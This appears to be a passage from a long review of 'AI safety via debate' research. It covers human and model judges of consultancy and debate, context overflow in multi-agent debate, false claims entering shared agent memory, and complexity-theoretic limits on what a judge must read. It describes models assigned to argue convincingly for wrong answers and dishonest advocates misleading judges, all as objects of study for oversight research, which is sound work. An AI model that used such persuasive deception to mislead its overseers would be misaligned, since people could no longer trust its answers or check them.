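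Michael and colleagues chose the harsher version, in which the consultant's answer is assigned, to represent the worst outcome of training on human ratings. Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and if the raters can't tell a true answer from a convincing one, training rewards convincing answers whether or not they are true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure as consultancy, because one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. An ordinary chatbot is usually trying to be right, so the open version describes everyday use better, while the assigned version describes a model that has learned to mislead.

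Kenton and colleagues ran open versions of consultancy and debate. On the hidden-article tasks, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy. But when the model had chosen the wrong answer, judges were much better at noticing it in open debate. Debate also led them to doubt some right answers. So the better procedure depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm an unnoticed mistake does.

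### Debates about code, puzzles and mathematics

In most of the experiments from 2026, the judge can see all the material. In February, Elasky and Nakasako reported debates on programming tasks and on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from examples. The debaters could propose whatever solution they believed in, and the judge could accept both, one or neither. GPT-5-nano judged debates by the stronger GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates by the stronger Qwen3-8B.

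Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. The judge did at least as well when shown only the proposed solutions, without any speeches, so any gain over answering alone came from seeing a stronger model's answers.

Debate misled the judge most when both debaters were wrong. In programming debates between two copies of GPT-5-mini, the judge accepted 30% of incorrect solutions after seeing only the solutions, 39% after two consultancies and 90% after a debate. When neither solution worked, the judge's verdict was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancies. Elasky and Nakasako think two confident debaters answering each other's objections give the impression that one of them must be right.

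In the story experiments, one of the two answers is always right, so the judge never has to reject both. The same is true for a court choosing between guilty and not guilty. But when someone is choosing between two diagnoses or two engineering plans, both may be wrong.

The one encouraging sign came from the puzzles. When one GPT-5-mini proposed a solution and another criticised it, choosing the best of four drafts of each speech raised the judge's accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1%. The same selection lowered accuracy under consultancy from 78.0% to 75.0%.

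In May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported better results with a different format in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model, the proposer, writes a solution, a critic (usually a second copy of the same model) decides whether to agree with it, and the judge rules on that solution. They compared debate with open consultancy on 976 competitive programming problems and 120 harder ARC puzzles. Debate helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge, mainly because judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions while rejecting about as many right ones.

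Debate had no clear effect in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. These judges also tended to summarise the critic's remarks instead of checking them. In one of these pairings, the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts in consultancies, but in only 16–31% once a critic spoke.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up post in June by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics. The middle columns of the table give macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. A judge who always agreed with a proposer who was right 60.8% of the time would score 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

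| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in plain accuracy, debate over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 10.8 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.3 |
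| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 1.5 |

Elasky and colleagues count five successes in the eight rows, but the mathematics rows look weaker when compared with the "solution only" column. Consultancy did harm in those rows because a one-sided defence led judges to accept wrong solutions. The gpt-oss judge scored higher after a debate than after a consultancy, but no higher than a judge who saw only the solution. Debate beats both alternatives by about 0.05 or more in four rows.

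The judges may also be following the critic more than weighing its arguments. With the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of this gap arises because the questions critics get wrong are harder. A commenter on the post objected that the format isn't adversarial debate, since the critic may agree, and called it a grader with some scaffolding. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it is collaborative. In these experiments, challenges to an answer come from a critic who sincerely disagrees, and nobody has to defend an answer they reject.

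All these judges were language models, so the results may understate what debate can do for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) tested both people without expertise in the subject and eight language models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5.2, as judges of debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The judges had access to all the text, and the debaters' advantage was their greater ability, as measured by benchmarks. The people corrected their judgments through debate, but the weaker models did not. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, however, debate added 28 points for both people and the language model, compared with judging without help.

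### What produces the gain?

Debate could help a judge because the judge sees more of the source, because debaters expose each other's false claims, or because the truth is easier to defend. Simply comparing debate with consultancy can't separate these explanations, because adding a second speaker at once gives the judge quotations chosen by someone else, objections, and the chance to compare a true case with a false one.

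Quotations were the only thing that helped the hurried readers in the first study by Parrish and colleagues. Khan and colleagues ran debates with quotations only, arguments only, or both. The language-model judge did worst with arguments only, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily, and best with quotations only, so the debaters' own words helped the wrong side. The results therefore depend on the software that checks quotations. Without it, a debater could invent a different story, and a judge who hadn't read the real one could not find out.

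In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right more often after debates than after consultancies, even though human debaters revealed less of the story on average (3.5%) than consultants did (5.8%). So the amount of text revealed doesn't explain debate's advantage. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and leave out the one line that matters, and the judge can't tell whether the consultant is hiding such a line or none exists.

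A judge can get quotations from both sides without a debate if two consultants argue for opposite answers and neither sees what the other writes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with this setup, called double consultancy, using models trained to win debates about stories the judge had not read. In a variant called ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses each consultant separately and the researchers combine the verdicts.

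| Procedure | Judge right, easy questions | Judge right, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat a single consultant by 9 points on both easy and hard questions. On the easy questions, 8.7 of those points came from hearing a separate case for each answer, and only 0.3 from letting the speakers rebut each other. On the hard questions, the corresponding figures were 5.3 and 3.7. Rebuttal may therefore matter more when the evidence is harder to read, although the excerpted figures don't include a margin of error for that difference.

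Most other tests of rebuttal found no benefit. Adding counter-arguments didn't help in the study by Parrish and colleagues. Judges in the training study were as accurate after one round of debate as after two. Khan and colleagues found that language-model judges did best after one or two rounds, and that weaker judges got worse with more rounds. Kenton and colleagues saw no gain from three rounds over one. In the experiments with a proposer and a critic, debates with and without rebuttals led to the same verdict 94–99% of the time in the pairings where debate helped.

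These comparisons don't rule out that the prospect of a rebuttal keeps debaters honest. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when an opponent who has read the story lets it stand, which would explain why debaters needed fewer quotations than consultants. A debater who expects a reply may also avoid lying. Models that are only prompted to debate may not plan that far ahead, and finding out whether they can learn to would take long training against a judge. But that training might also teach them to make arguments too complicated for anyone to refute in time.

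To test whether the truth is easier to defend, researchers give the same debater the right answer in some debates and the wrong one in others. Khan and colleagues found that every model won more often with the right answer, and that the gap grew as the models became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues also found an advantage for the right answer, but it grew only slightly with persuasiveness on the hidden-article tasks and showed no clear trend on the others.

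Some of this advantage may come from training. Most models are trained to be honest, so they argue for a false answer half-heartedly or concede. Khan and colleagues chose the most tempting wrong answers partly to prevent this. If a debater with the wrong answer always gave up, the judge would never be wrong, but the procedure would be useless against a model that was mistaken or willing to lie. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a study in which people who couldn't program judged debates about what a piece of code would output. The researchers dropped the study in that form after two pilots, chiefly because GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wouldn't argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

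## What happens when a debate outgrows a language model's context window?

The debates about hidden stories were short enough for any judge to reread. But newer models often write thousands of words of reasoning before answering, and a debate between several of them can grow too long to fit in any one model's context window.

### How fast a transcript grows

Language models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A thousand tokens make roughly 750 English words. The context window has to hold both the text a model reads and the text it writes.

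Suppose n debaters each speak once per round and keep the whole conversation in context. If a turn takes T tokens, a debater starting round r has to read n × (r − 1) × T tokens and needs room for T more. The table gives the totals for three debaters who use 5,000 tokens a turn, excluding the question.

| Round | Tokens to read | Tokens to write | Window needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
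| 2 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 35,000 |

Suppose three debaters each write 5,000 tokens per turn, with all earlier turns in context. A window of 32,000 tokens is big enough for the first two rounds. In the third, the six earlier turns take up 30,000 tokens, which leaves each debater only 2,000. A model that reasons first and answers at the end would run out of room before it reached the answer. With seven debaters, each would need 40,000 tokens in round 2, already more than the window holds. A judge would need 45,000 tokens to read all nine turns of the three-debater debate.

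Rereading also costs money. The three debaters write 45,000 tokens in total but read 135,000, because each one rereads the earlier turns every round. Nine independent answers, each as long as one turn, would take the same amount of writing but almost no reading.

### Empty answers that counted as wrong

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran into the context limit while testing 23 open-weight models. Groups of three, five or seven debaters answered a question, read one another's answers, revised their own over two more rounds and then voted. Unlike advocates, the debaters had no assigned sides. For comparison, the same model answered the question independently as many times as the whole group had (nine times for a group of three), and its most common answer was used.

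Debate initially scored 1.84 percentage points lower than independent answers. But five of the models reason at great length, and the software running them limited the context window to between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Once the transcript had filled the window, these models returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked as wrong. In some debates between seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B, 93% to 100% of the answers in the last round were empty.

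Leaving out the affected runs cut debate's deficit to 0.30 points, and repeating them with a 131,000-token window cut it to 0.06. The deficit is an average over 276 comparisons, and the five models account for at most 60 of them, so the fault must have lowered those models' scores by about eight points per comparison on average. In one test on hard science questions, Qwen3.5-27B was right 24% of the time with a 16,000-token window and 82% with the larger one.

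With the fault corrected, debate in groups of three was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 80.4% for a single answer and 84.8% for nine independent answers from the same model. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as the nine answers, close to the factor of four in the example above.

A larger window only postpones the problem. When Ferreira and colleagues let each of three debaters reason for up to about 41,000 tokens per turn, the prompts in round 3 reached 100,000 to 112,000 tokens, and the software had to shorten the last turns to fit the window.

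### What to check in other debate results

Overflow gets worse with more debaters, more rounds and longer reasoning. A researcher who didn't check for empty answers could easily conclude that large groups deliberate badly, or that models that reason at length are poor debaters. A study that reports either result should also give the share of empty answers in each round.

Token limits can also favour debate. On the hard science questions, debate at first seemed to beat independent answers by 3.2 points, though chance could explain the gap. Ferreira and colleagues then found that their software, which identified reasoning models by name, had missed eight of them and given them about 4,000 tokens to think with instead of 41,000. This hurt independent answers more, because a model working alone often ran out of tokens halfway through a derivation, while a debater in a later round could start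 from the others' conclusions. With the full allowance, debate scored 54.3% and independent answers 54.9%.

One row of their results on a harder set of academic questions may still contain such a fault. Qwen3.5-27B was right 78% of the time alone but 53% of the time in a debate. That drop is surprisingly large for a model that mostly did as well or better in debates on the main tests.

Overflow can't explain the results of the debates about hidden stories, which stayed far below any of these limits.

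### Transcripts that fit but mislead

A longer debate can also mislead a judge while it still fits in the context window. In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models factual questions, each with a passage that was either correct or altered. One altered passage dated an Iranian census to 1966 instead of 2006. One debater defended the passage's answer, and the other defended the answer the model had given from memory. The judge, another copy of the same model, saw the question, the passage and the transcript. Each turn was limited to 300 tokens, so even five rounds took only a few thousand tokens.

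| Model | Right after 1 round, correct passage | Right after 5 rounds, correct passage | Right after 1 round, altered passage | Right after 5 rounds, altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7% | 90.3% | 24.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 96.0% | 57.3% | 45.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 55.7% | 97.0% | 26.3% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 61.7% | 99.3% | 50.3% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.7% | 93.3% | 35.7% | 25.7% |

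After longer debates, the judges trusted the passage more, whether or not it was correct. They most often missed small alterations. With the smallest changes, Claude Sonnet 3.7's accuracy fell from 46.7% after one round to 3.3% after five, while with the largest it fell only from 56.7% to 46.7%.

Whether extra rounds help depends on how often passages are wrong. For GPT-4o, five rounds score 26 points higher than one round on correct passages and 12 points lower on altered ones, so they are better overall unless more than about two thirds of passages are wrong. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, going from three rounds to five gains 0.7 points on correct passages and loses 5.3 on altered ones, so it helps overall only if fewer than about one passage in nine is wrong. All five models are from early 2025 or earlier, and current judges may be harder to mislead.

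A likely reason for the shift is that the debater defending the passage could point to its text in every round, while the opponent had only the model's memory to draw on. Extra rounds gave the opponent no new evidence.

Long inputs also make some judges less accurate even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, asked judges to choose the better of two answers to questions about long texts, without a debate. Kev-4B, a small model that returns a probability for each option without writing out any reasoning, was right 78% of the time on inputs of about 4,000 tokens, 59% at 8,000 tokens, and 56% at 32,000, which is barely better than guessing. The much stronger GPT-5.6 averaged 81%, with no steady decline as inputs grew longer.

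If Subramanian's results carry over to transcripts, longer debates would most hurt weak judges, whom researchers often deliberately pair with strong debaters.

A window limit can also distort a judge's score. Two of the judges in Subramanian's study had 32,000-token windows and rejected longer inputs, and Subramanian counted these rejections as errors. One of these judges, d1-ultra, scored 45.9% overall but 73.8% on the inputs it accepted.

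### Shortening the history

The simplest remedy is to end the debate after fewer rounds. In ten mixed groups of three models, Ferreira and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 84.6% after one round to 87.2% after two, then stayed within about half a point of that through round five. In the example with 5,000-token turns, two rounds fit easily in a 32,000-token window.

Other researchers keep the rounds and cut what each debater rereads:

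- In *Remember and Reweight* (2026), each debater gets its own last answer, a summary of the previous round and the share of debaters who back the most popular answer, along with notes retrieved from past debates. The prompt hardly grows as debaters join, although telling them which way the group leans may encourage them to conform.
- *Self-signals Driven Multi-LLM Debate for Efficient and Accurate Reasoning* (2025) describes a program that keeps the parts of the other debaters' answers to which the model pays most attention. This resembles weight-minded forgetting, as long as the model attends to what matters.
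- Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate*, turn the transcript into compact images, which cuts the input by more than 92%. A 30,000-token history would shrink to under 2,400.

Wu and colleagues object that small losses accumulate when a debate is summarised repeatedly. If each summary is written from the previous one and has a 90% chance of keeping a particular detail, that detail has only a 66% chance of surviving four summaries. They argue that a group can recover what any one compressed history leaves out, because different debaters lose different details. But that depends on the debaters being different. In the simulated juries, members that followed the same forgetting rule tended to lose the same facts.

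In *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026), each debater grades the previous round's answers and removes those that seem wrong before answering again. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater who sees k wrong answers is right with probability e^(−αk), where α measures how easily wrong answers mislead.

| How easily wrong answers mislead | Plain debate | Debate with one wrong answer removed | Six independent answers and a vote |
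|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.3 | 76% | 92% | 68% |
| α = 0.5 | 60% | 86% | 68% |

Tian and colleagues argue that plain debate can do no better than voting over independent answers. In this example, that limit holds for debaters who are easily misled but not for those who are harder to mislead. Removing a wrong answer helps a great deal in both cases.

The figures for debate with a wrong answer removed assume that debaters can tell which answers are wrong, although the debaters are the same models that gave those answers. The formula also gives a debater a 100% chance of being right whenever no wrong answers remain, even if all three answers were wrong and the debater has nothing left to read. A debater that grades answers by how well they agree with its own would in effect practise coherence-minded forgetting, which split simulated groups into camps. Still, Tian and colleagues report that masking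 generally did better than plain debate on benchmarks of mathematics and language understanding.

### The same budget for one model

If plain debate does no better than independent answers, improving on it is weak evidence that a method is useful. Ferreira and colleagues compared the larger window with independent answers on a matched budget, and the two tied. Tian and colleagues present masking mainly as an improvement on plain debate, and Wu and colleagues emphasise how many tokens their images save. A debate with a shortened history could beat plain debate and save tokens, and still be a poor use of the tokens it needs.

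Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one model working alone with five ways of dividing the work, giving each arrangement the same number of thinking tokens. The questions required several steps of reasoning about world knowledge. In the debate version, two debaters answered separately and criticised each other, and another step combined the results. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single model was the best or statistically tied with the best. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0% and debate 38.0%. With 100 tokens, debate led by 37.0% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela note that models do hardly any useful reasoning with so few tokens.

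Systems given the same reasoning budget may use different amounts of it. Gemini models working alone tended to write much less reasoning than the budget allowed, while several calls to the same model produced more, which made the divided versions look better than they should have.

Tran and Kiela explain the single model's advantage with the *data processing inequality*, a theorem from information theory. If one agent reads a contract and sends a note to another, the note can't give the second agent more information about the contract than the contract itself contains. An ideal reader of the whole text therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of notes. But real models miss things in long texts, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a model that does so will do better than a reader of good notes. So dividing the work is most likely to help where a model reads badly, as Kev-4B did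 beyond 4,000 tokens.

Suppose four debaters with 32,000-token context windows split a 100,000-token case file evenly. Each reads 25,000 tokens, which leaves 7,000 for the discussion. If each turn takes 1,000 tokens, there is room for two rounds. In round 3, a debater would need 25,000 tokens for its part of the file, 8,000 for the earlier turns and 1,000 for its own turn, which is 2,000 more than its window holds.

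Dividing the file by pages also creates a hidden profile, because facts that matter only in combination may end up with different debaters, who have no reason to mention them. Assigning the debaters opposite sides doesn't overcome the context limit, because an advocate needs to know the whole file to find the best reply. Two advocates could each read the file in parts and take notes, but they would then be arguing from their notes instead of the full text.

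### Keeping both sides in a small store

A group of models can write its findings to a shared store instead of passing around a full transcript. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested what happens when false claims enter it. Teams of six agents read invented sources and proposed claims over six rounds, and various rules decided which claims the store accepted. Another model then answered a question using only the store and had to reply "unknown" if the store didn't settle it.

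| False claims in the store | True claim also there? | Questions asked | Gave the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 707 | 0% |
| 1 | No | 553 | 98% |
| 1 | Yes | 160 | 15% |
| 2 | Yes | 8 | 0% |
| 3 or more | No | 57 | 89% |
| 3 or more | Yes | 24 | 42% |

When the store held a false claim and nothing against it, the models almost always gave that claim as their answer, even Claude Opus 5, by far the strongest of the four tested. The instructions partly explain this, because they allowed the models to use only what was in the store. When the store also held one true claim, the models gave only the false answer in 24 of 160 cases (15%) and both answers in another 46, so the false answer appeared in 44% of cases. The rate was 16% for Claude Opus 5 and 60% for Qwen3.5-9B.

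The protection seems to fade when false claims pile up, but the evidence is weak. It rests on 24 questions, and none of the eight answers with two false claims was wrong. The models may also differ between rows. When the store accepted everything, agents on Llama-3.1-8B proposed about seven false claims per run, while the other models averaged fewer than one, so stores with three or more false claims probably came mostly from Llama.

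The true claim also had an advantage, because all the cases with both kinds of claim came from scenarios in which an official record confirmed the truth two rounds after the conflict began. In one, two agents read conflicting accounts of whom a county board had appointed as its head, and a local register later confirmed which was right. A reader may have followed the confirmation instead of weighing the two sides.

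These figures roughly indicate when a store with little room should keep one claim from each side. If it keeps only the claim that seems right, and that claim is false a fraction s of the time, the reader gives the false answer about 0.98 × s of the time. If it keeps both, the reader gives the false answer 15% of the time, so keeping both is better when s is above about 15%. If answers that mention both claims also count as failures, keeping both is better only when s is above about 45%. By that measure, a team that usually picks the right claim would do better to keep only that one, although "the sources disagree" is often the more useful answer.

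A store can also save space by refusing repeated claims, but that worked poorly. Rules that counted copies of one source as a single source admitted only 5% to 13% of true claims, because few true claims had a second independent source. They still admitted most reworded false claims. The rule that accepted only claims from sources labelled authoritative kept false answers lowest, at 6% to 9% of runs, but it failed in 70% of runs when a reworded false claim carried that label.

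Li and colleagues varied which claims could enter the store but did not limit how many it could hold, so they did not test which claims to drop when it is full. No one argued for a claim once it was in the store, either. An advocate for the true claim could point the reader to the official record, while an advocate for the false one could keep adding reworded versions of it.

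## How little of a debate does a judge need to read, in theory?

An advocate who points to the one record that settles a dispute saves the judge from reading all the others. Complexity theorists, who study how much time, memory and reading a problem requires, have worked out how much a judge can gain from this kind of help. Their judges follow rules exactly and most of their advocates have unlimited computing power, so the results are closer to an upper limit on what debate could do than to a forecast of real debates.

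### Which questions a debate can settle

Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length n of the question. The class *P* contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as n² steps. For a question of 1,000 bits, n² is a million, which is easy for a computer, while 2ⁿ has 302 digits. *NP* contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as with a completed sudoku.

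*PSPACE* contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding who can force a win in a game where two players take turns setting switches on or off, one trying to satisfy a list of conditions and the other trying to break at least one. This seems to require exploring a vast tree of moves and replies, but the computer can reuse the same memory for each branch. PSPACE includes P and NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger.

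If one advocate speaks once, a polynomial-time judge can settle the problems in NP, because the advocate supplies a solution and the judge checks it. If two opposed advocates take turns, and the number of speeches can grow with the size of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE and no others. Irving and colleagues based the theoretical case for their 2018 proposal on this result. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* traces the mathematics back to 1976 work by Chandra and Stockmeyer. Replies therefore add a great deal in theory, but experiments with language models have mostly found that extra rounds of rebuttal add nothing.

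The proof works by repeated halving. Suppose a computer with 1,000 bits of memory runs for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, and one advocate, Alice, says it ends with "yes" while her opponent, Bob, says it doesn't.

1. Alice writes down what she says the memory contained halfway through the run.
2. If her final answer is false, at least one of the two halves must contain an error, and Bob says which.
3. Alice writes down the memory at the midpoint of that half, and Bob chooses again.
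4. After 1,000 rounds, only one step is left, and the judge checks whether it follows the computer's rules.

Alice has written about a million bits by then, and nobody could write out the whole run. But to choose the right half each time, Bob has to know what the memory really contained after an astronomical number of steps.

### Checking one step in a million

This result limits the judge's computing time but still lets the judge read the whole transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask how little of the transcript the judge needs to read. They use query complexity, the total number of bits the judge reads from the question and the transcript. The judge can choose each bit based on the bits already read, and the honest side must be able to force the right verdict whatever the other side does.

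Their main tool is *cross-examination*. One advocate writes out every step of a computation, the other picks one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Each step is a *gate*, which takes two bits and produces one. An AND gate produces 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate produces 1 if at least one is.

Suppose a computation has three gates. Gate 1 combines the first two bits of the question with AND, gate 2 does the same for the last two, and gate 3 combines the results with OR. If the question is 1, 1, 0, 1, gate 1 gives 1, gate 2 gives 0, and gate 3 gives the answer, 1. Alice wants the judge to believe that the answer is 0. If she writes 0 for gate 1, Bob points to it, and the judge sees that both inputs are 1. If she writes 1 for gate 1, she has to lie at gate 3, so Bob points there, and the judge sees that one of the inputs is 1. If Alice wrote every gate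 correctly, Bob would have no error to point to.

The judge reads Bob's pointer, then Alice's value for that gate, and finally the gate's two inputs. Naming one of 1,048,576 gates takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so the total is at most

log₂(1,048,576) + 3 = 23 bits.

Without Bob, the judge would have to look up more than three million values to check every gate. Doubling the size of the computation adds only one bit to what the judge reads, so a computation of about a trillion gates (2⁴⁰) needs 43 bits. The same principle applies to the friend who names three weekdays to persuade a judge while a rival shows that one of them is false.

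Some debates can be judged without anyone writing out the computation. Suppose 1,023 gates form a tree over 1,024 bits, with AND and OR alternating from level to level. Alice argues that the output is 0, and Bob argues that it is 1. At each AND gate, Alice picks an input that she says is 0. At each OR gate, Bob picks an input that he says is 1. After ten choices they reach one of the 1,024 bits, and Alice wins if it is 0. The judge reads eleven bits, one for each choice plus the final bit.

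### The least a judge can read

Alice can also write out the judge's computation. Suppose the judge would normally need a circuit of a billion gates to decide who won a long debate. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one he thinks is wrong. The judge reads about 33 bits to check that gate and never reads the whole debate.

Because this works for any polynomial-time judge, Brown-Cohen and colleagues could prove that *PSPACE/poly* is exactly the class of problems for which the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits (at most a fixed multiple of log n). The "/poly" means that the judge may use a polynomial-length hint, prepared in advance, that is the same for all questions of a given length.

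The judge can't do much better than that. A judge who reads three bits looks first at one place, then at one of two places depending on what was there, and then at one of four. That makes seven possible places, which is too few if the question has eight bits and all of them matter. In general, a judge who reads ℓ bits has at most 2^ℓ − 1 places to look, so the eleven bits for the tree are the fewest possible. Letting the judge toss coins and err up to a third of the time would save at most about three bits.

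For a question of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the judge's reading at around 20 bits, which is the minimum when every bit of the question matters. The upper limit they prove also depends on how complicated the original judge's work was. If that work took n³ gates for an n-bit question, the judge would read up to 63 bits, but Alice would have to write a billion billion gate values, or about 125 petabytes.

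The remaining gap is hard to close. If a problem needs only 8n gates, the judge reads between roughly log n and log n + 6 bits. Proving that some problem in NP needs at least log n + 6 bits would prove that it needs at least 8n gates. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues published their paper in February 2026, the best proven lower bound for a problem in NP was about 5n gates.

A judge who tosses coins can read even less of the transcript. Drucker describes a theorem by Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor that covers every problem in PSPACE. The judge uses about log n coin tosses to choose where to look and reads a constant number of bits of the debate, however long it is, not counting what the judge reads of the question. In Drucker's version, the advocates must write in a code so redundant that a false case has errors in many places, so a few random checks have a fair chance of finding one.

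### Reading little and remembering little

The cross-examining judge reads 23 bits but must be able to jump to any place in the transcript, which means remembering a 20-bit pointer. A juror hears the case in order, can't go back, and may not have room for the pointer. Demirci and Say (2012), in *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness*, studied a judge more like this juror. This judge has a fixed number of memory states and hears the debate once, in order, without asking questions, but can reread the question being debated as often as necessary. Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz developed the results further in *The Complexity of Debate Checking*.

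If such a judge can't flip coins, a debate doesn't help it. It can still decide only the problems that a machine with a fixed number of states could decide alone. Such a machine can tell whether a pile of ballots contains an even number of votes for candidate A, but not whether A and B have equally many votes, because that requires a count that could grow without limit.

A judge who can toss a few coins in secret can check for a tie with very little memory. A person with two fingers could do it without counting, by repeatedly moving one finger to the next vote for A and the other to the next vote for B, and seeing whether both run out of votes at the same time. The judge has only one finger, so Alice, who says that it's a tie, announces what both fingers are touching at every step. The judge secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two fingers and follows it through the ballots. If there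 isn't a tie, Alice has to lie about one of the fingers, and the judge catches her at least half the time. After seven rounds, each with a new toss, a false claim has less than a 1% chance of surviving. The judge needs only seven coin tosses and a few dozen memory states, however many ballots there are, but has to listen to Alice describe the entire pile seven times.

Harder problems in P need more pointers into the input, and they also require choices. Alice makes some of these choices and Bob makes the rest, each trying to steer the process towards their own answer.

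| Judge's memory | Secret coin tosses | Problems that a debate can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | Those that a machine with fixed memory can solve alone |
| Fixed | A fixed number | All of P |
| Grows with log n | None | All of P |
| Grows with log n | Grows with log n | All of PSPACE, in polynomial time |

Coin tosses also saved memory for Hellman and Cover's three-state judge, but that judge still made many mistakes. Alice's judge does better because the ballots stay available for checking and each has a definite answer. None of the judges in the table ever loses a stored item, so these results don't cover the kind of forgetting that makes one-sided sharing useful in the simulated juries.

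A dishonest Alice can also avoid losing if she guesses which finger the judge isn't following. She can then announce endless ballots under it, and the judge will wait forever. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) solves this by having Bob concede the round as soon as Alice lies. If the judge was following the right finger, Alice loses the debate; otherwise the round ends and the judge tosses again. With enough rounds, the chance of a wrong verdict becomes as small as one likes, even if a debate that never ends counts as wrong. Bob must concede rounds he could have argued, and the debate may still never end if neither side follows its best strategy.

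A judge gains more power from questioning the advocates than from only listening to them. Demirci and colleagues cite Feige and Shamir's proof that a judge with fixed memory and unlimited time can decide any problem a computer can decide, if the judge can question two opposed advocates without either hearing the other's exchanges.

### When the judge gets the last step wrong

In cross-examination, the whole verdict depends on the judge's ruling on one step. If the judge errs at random 5% of the time, the verdict is wrong at most about 5% of the time, and repeating the check would lower that rate. Consistent errors are worse. Suppose Alice honestly writes out a million steps, and the judge always misjudges a type of step that makes up one in a thousand of them. A dishonest Bob could then win by challenging any one of about 1,000 steps.

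The theory also assumes that each step has a definite answer. An AND gate does, but two fair-minded jurors may disagree about whether a defendant acted reasonably. Later models replace the gates at the bottom of the argument with questions to a human, and treat the human's answers as true by definition. A perfect debate then reaches the conclusion that the human's answers would support, which may be false if those answers are biased.

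Some arguments may not break down into small questions. *The limits of AI safety via debate*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of explaining a scenario from the video game Fortnite to someone of far below average intelligence in 1800. Even with a good explanation, that person might never grasp electricity or the internet. Clever people today could have the same trouble following a much more capable machine. Cross-examination partly avoids this problem, because a judge can check a single gate without understanding the computation. But somebody must first turn the question into gates in a way the judge has reason to trust, and nobody knows how to do that for most questions people argue about.

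### Flaws that neither side can find

The most serious problem is the assumption that an honest advocate can always find the error. For example, if someone multiplies two secret prime numbers, each hundreds of digits long, a quick test shows that the product isn't prime, but no published method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time.

Alice nevertheless argues that the number is prime. She splits the range of possible factors into ten parts and says that none contains a factor. Bob has run the quick test, so he knows that at least one of these ten statements is false, but not which. If he guesses, Alice splits the part he picks into ten more and makes the same claim again. Only one factor is smaller than the square root of the number, so suppose Alice starts with only the numbers below the square root and always splits into ten equal parts. If Bob guesses blindly,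 he has about a one in a million chance of still being on the right track after six rounds.

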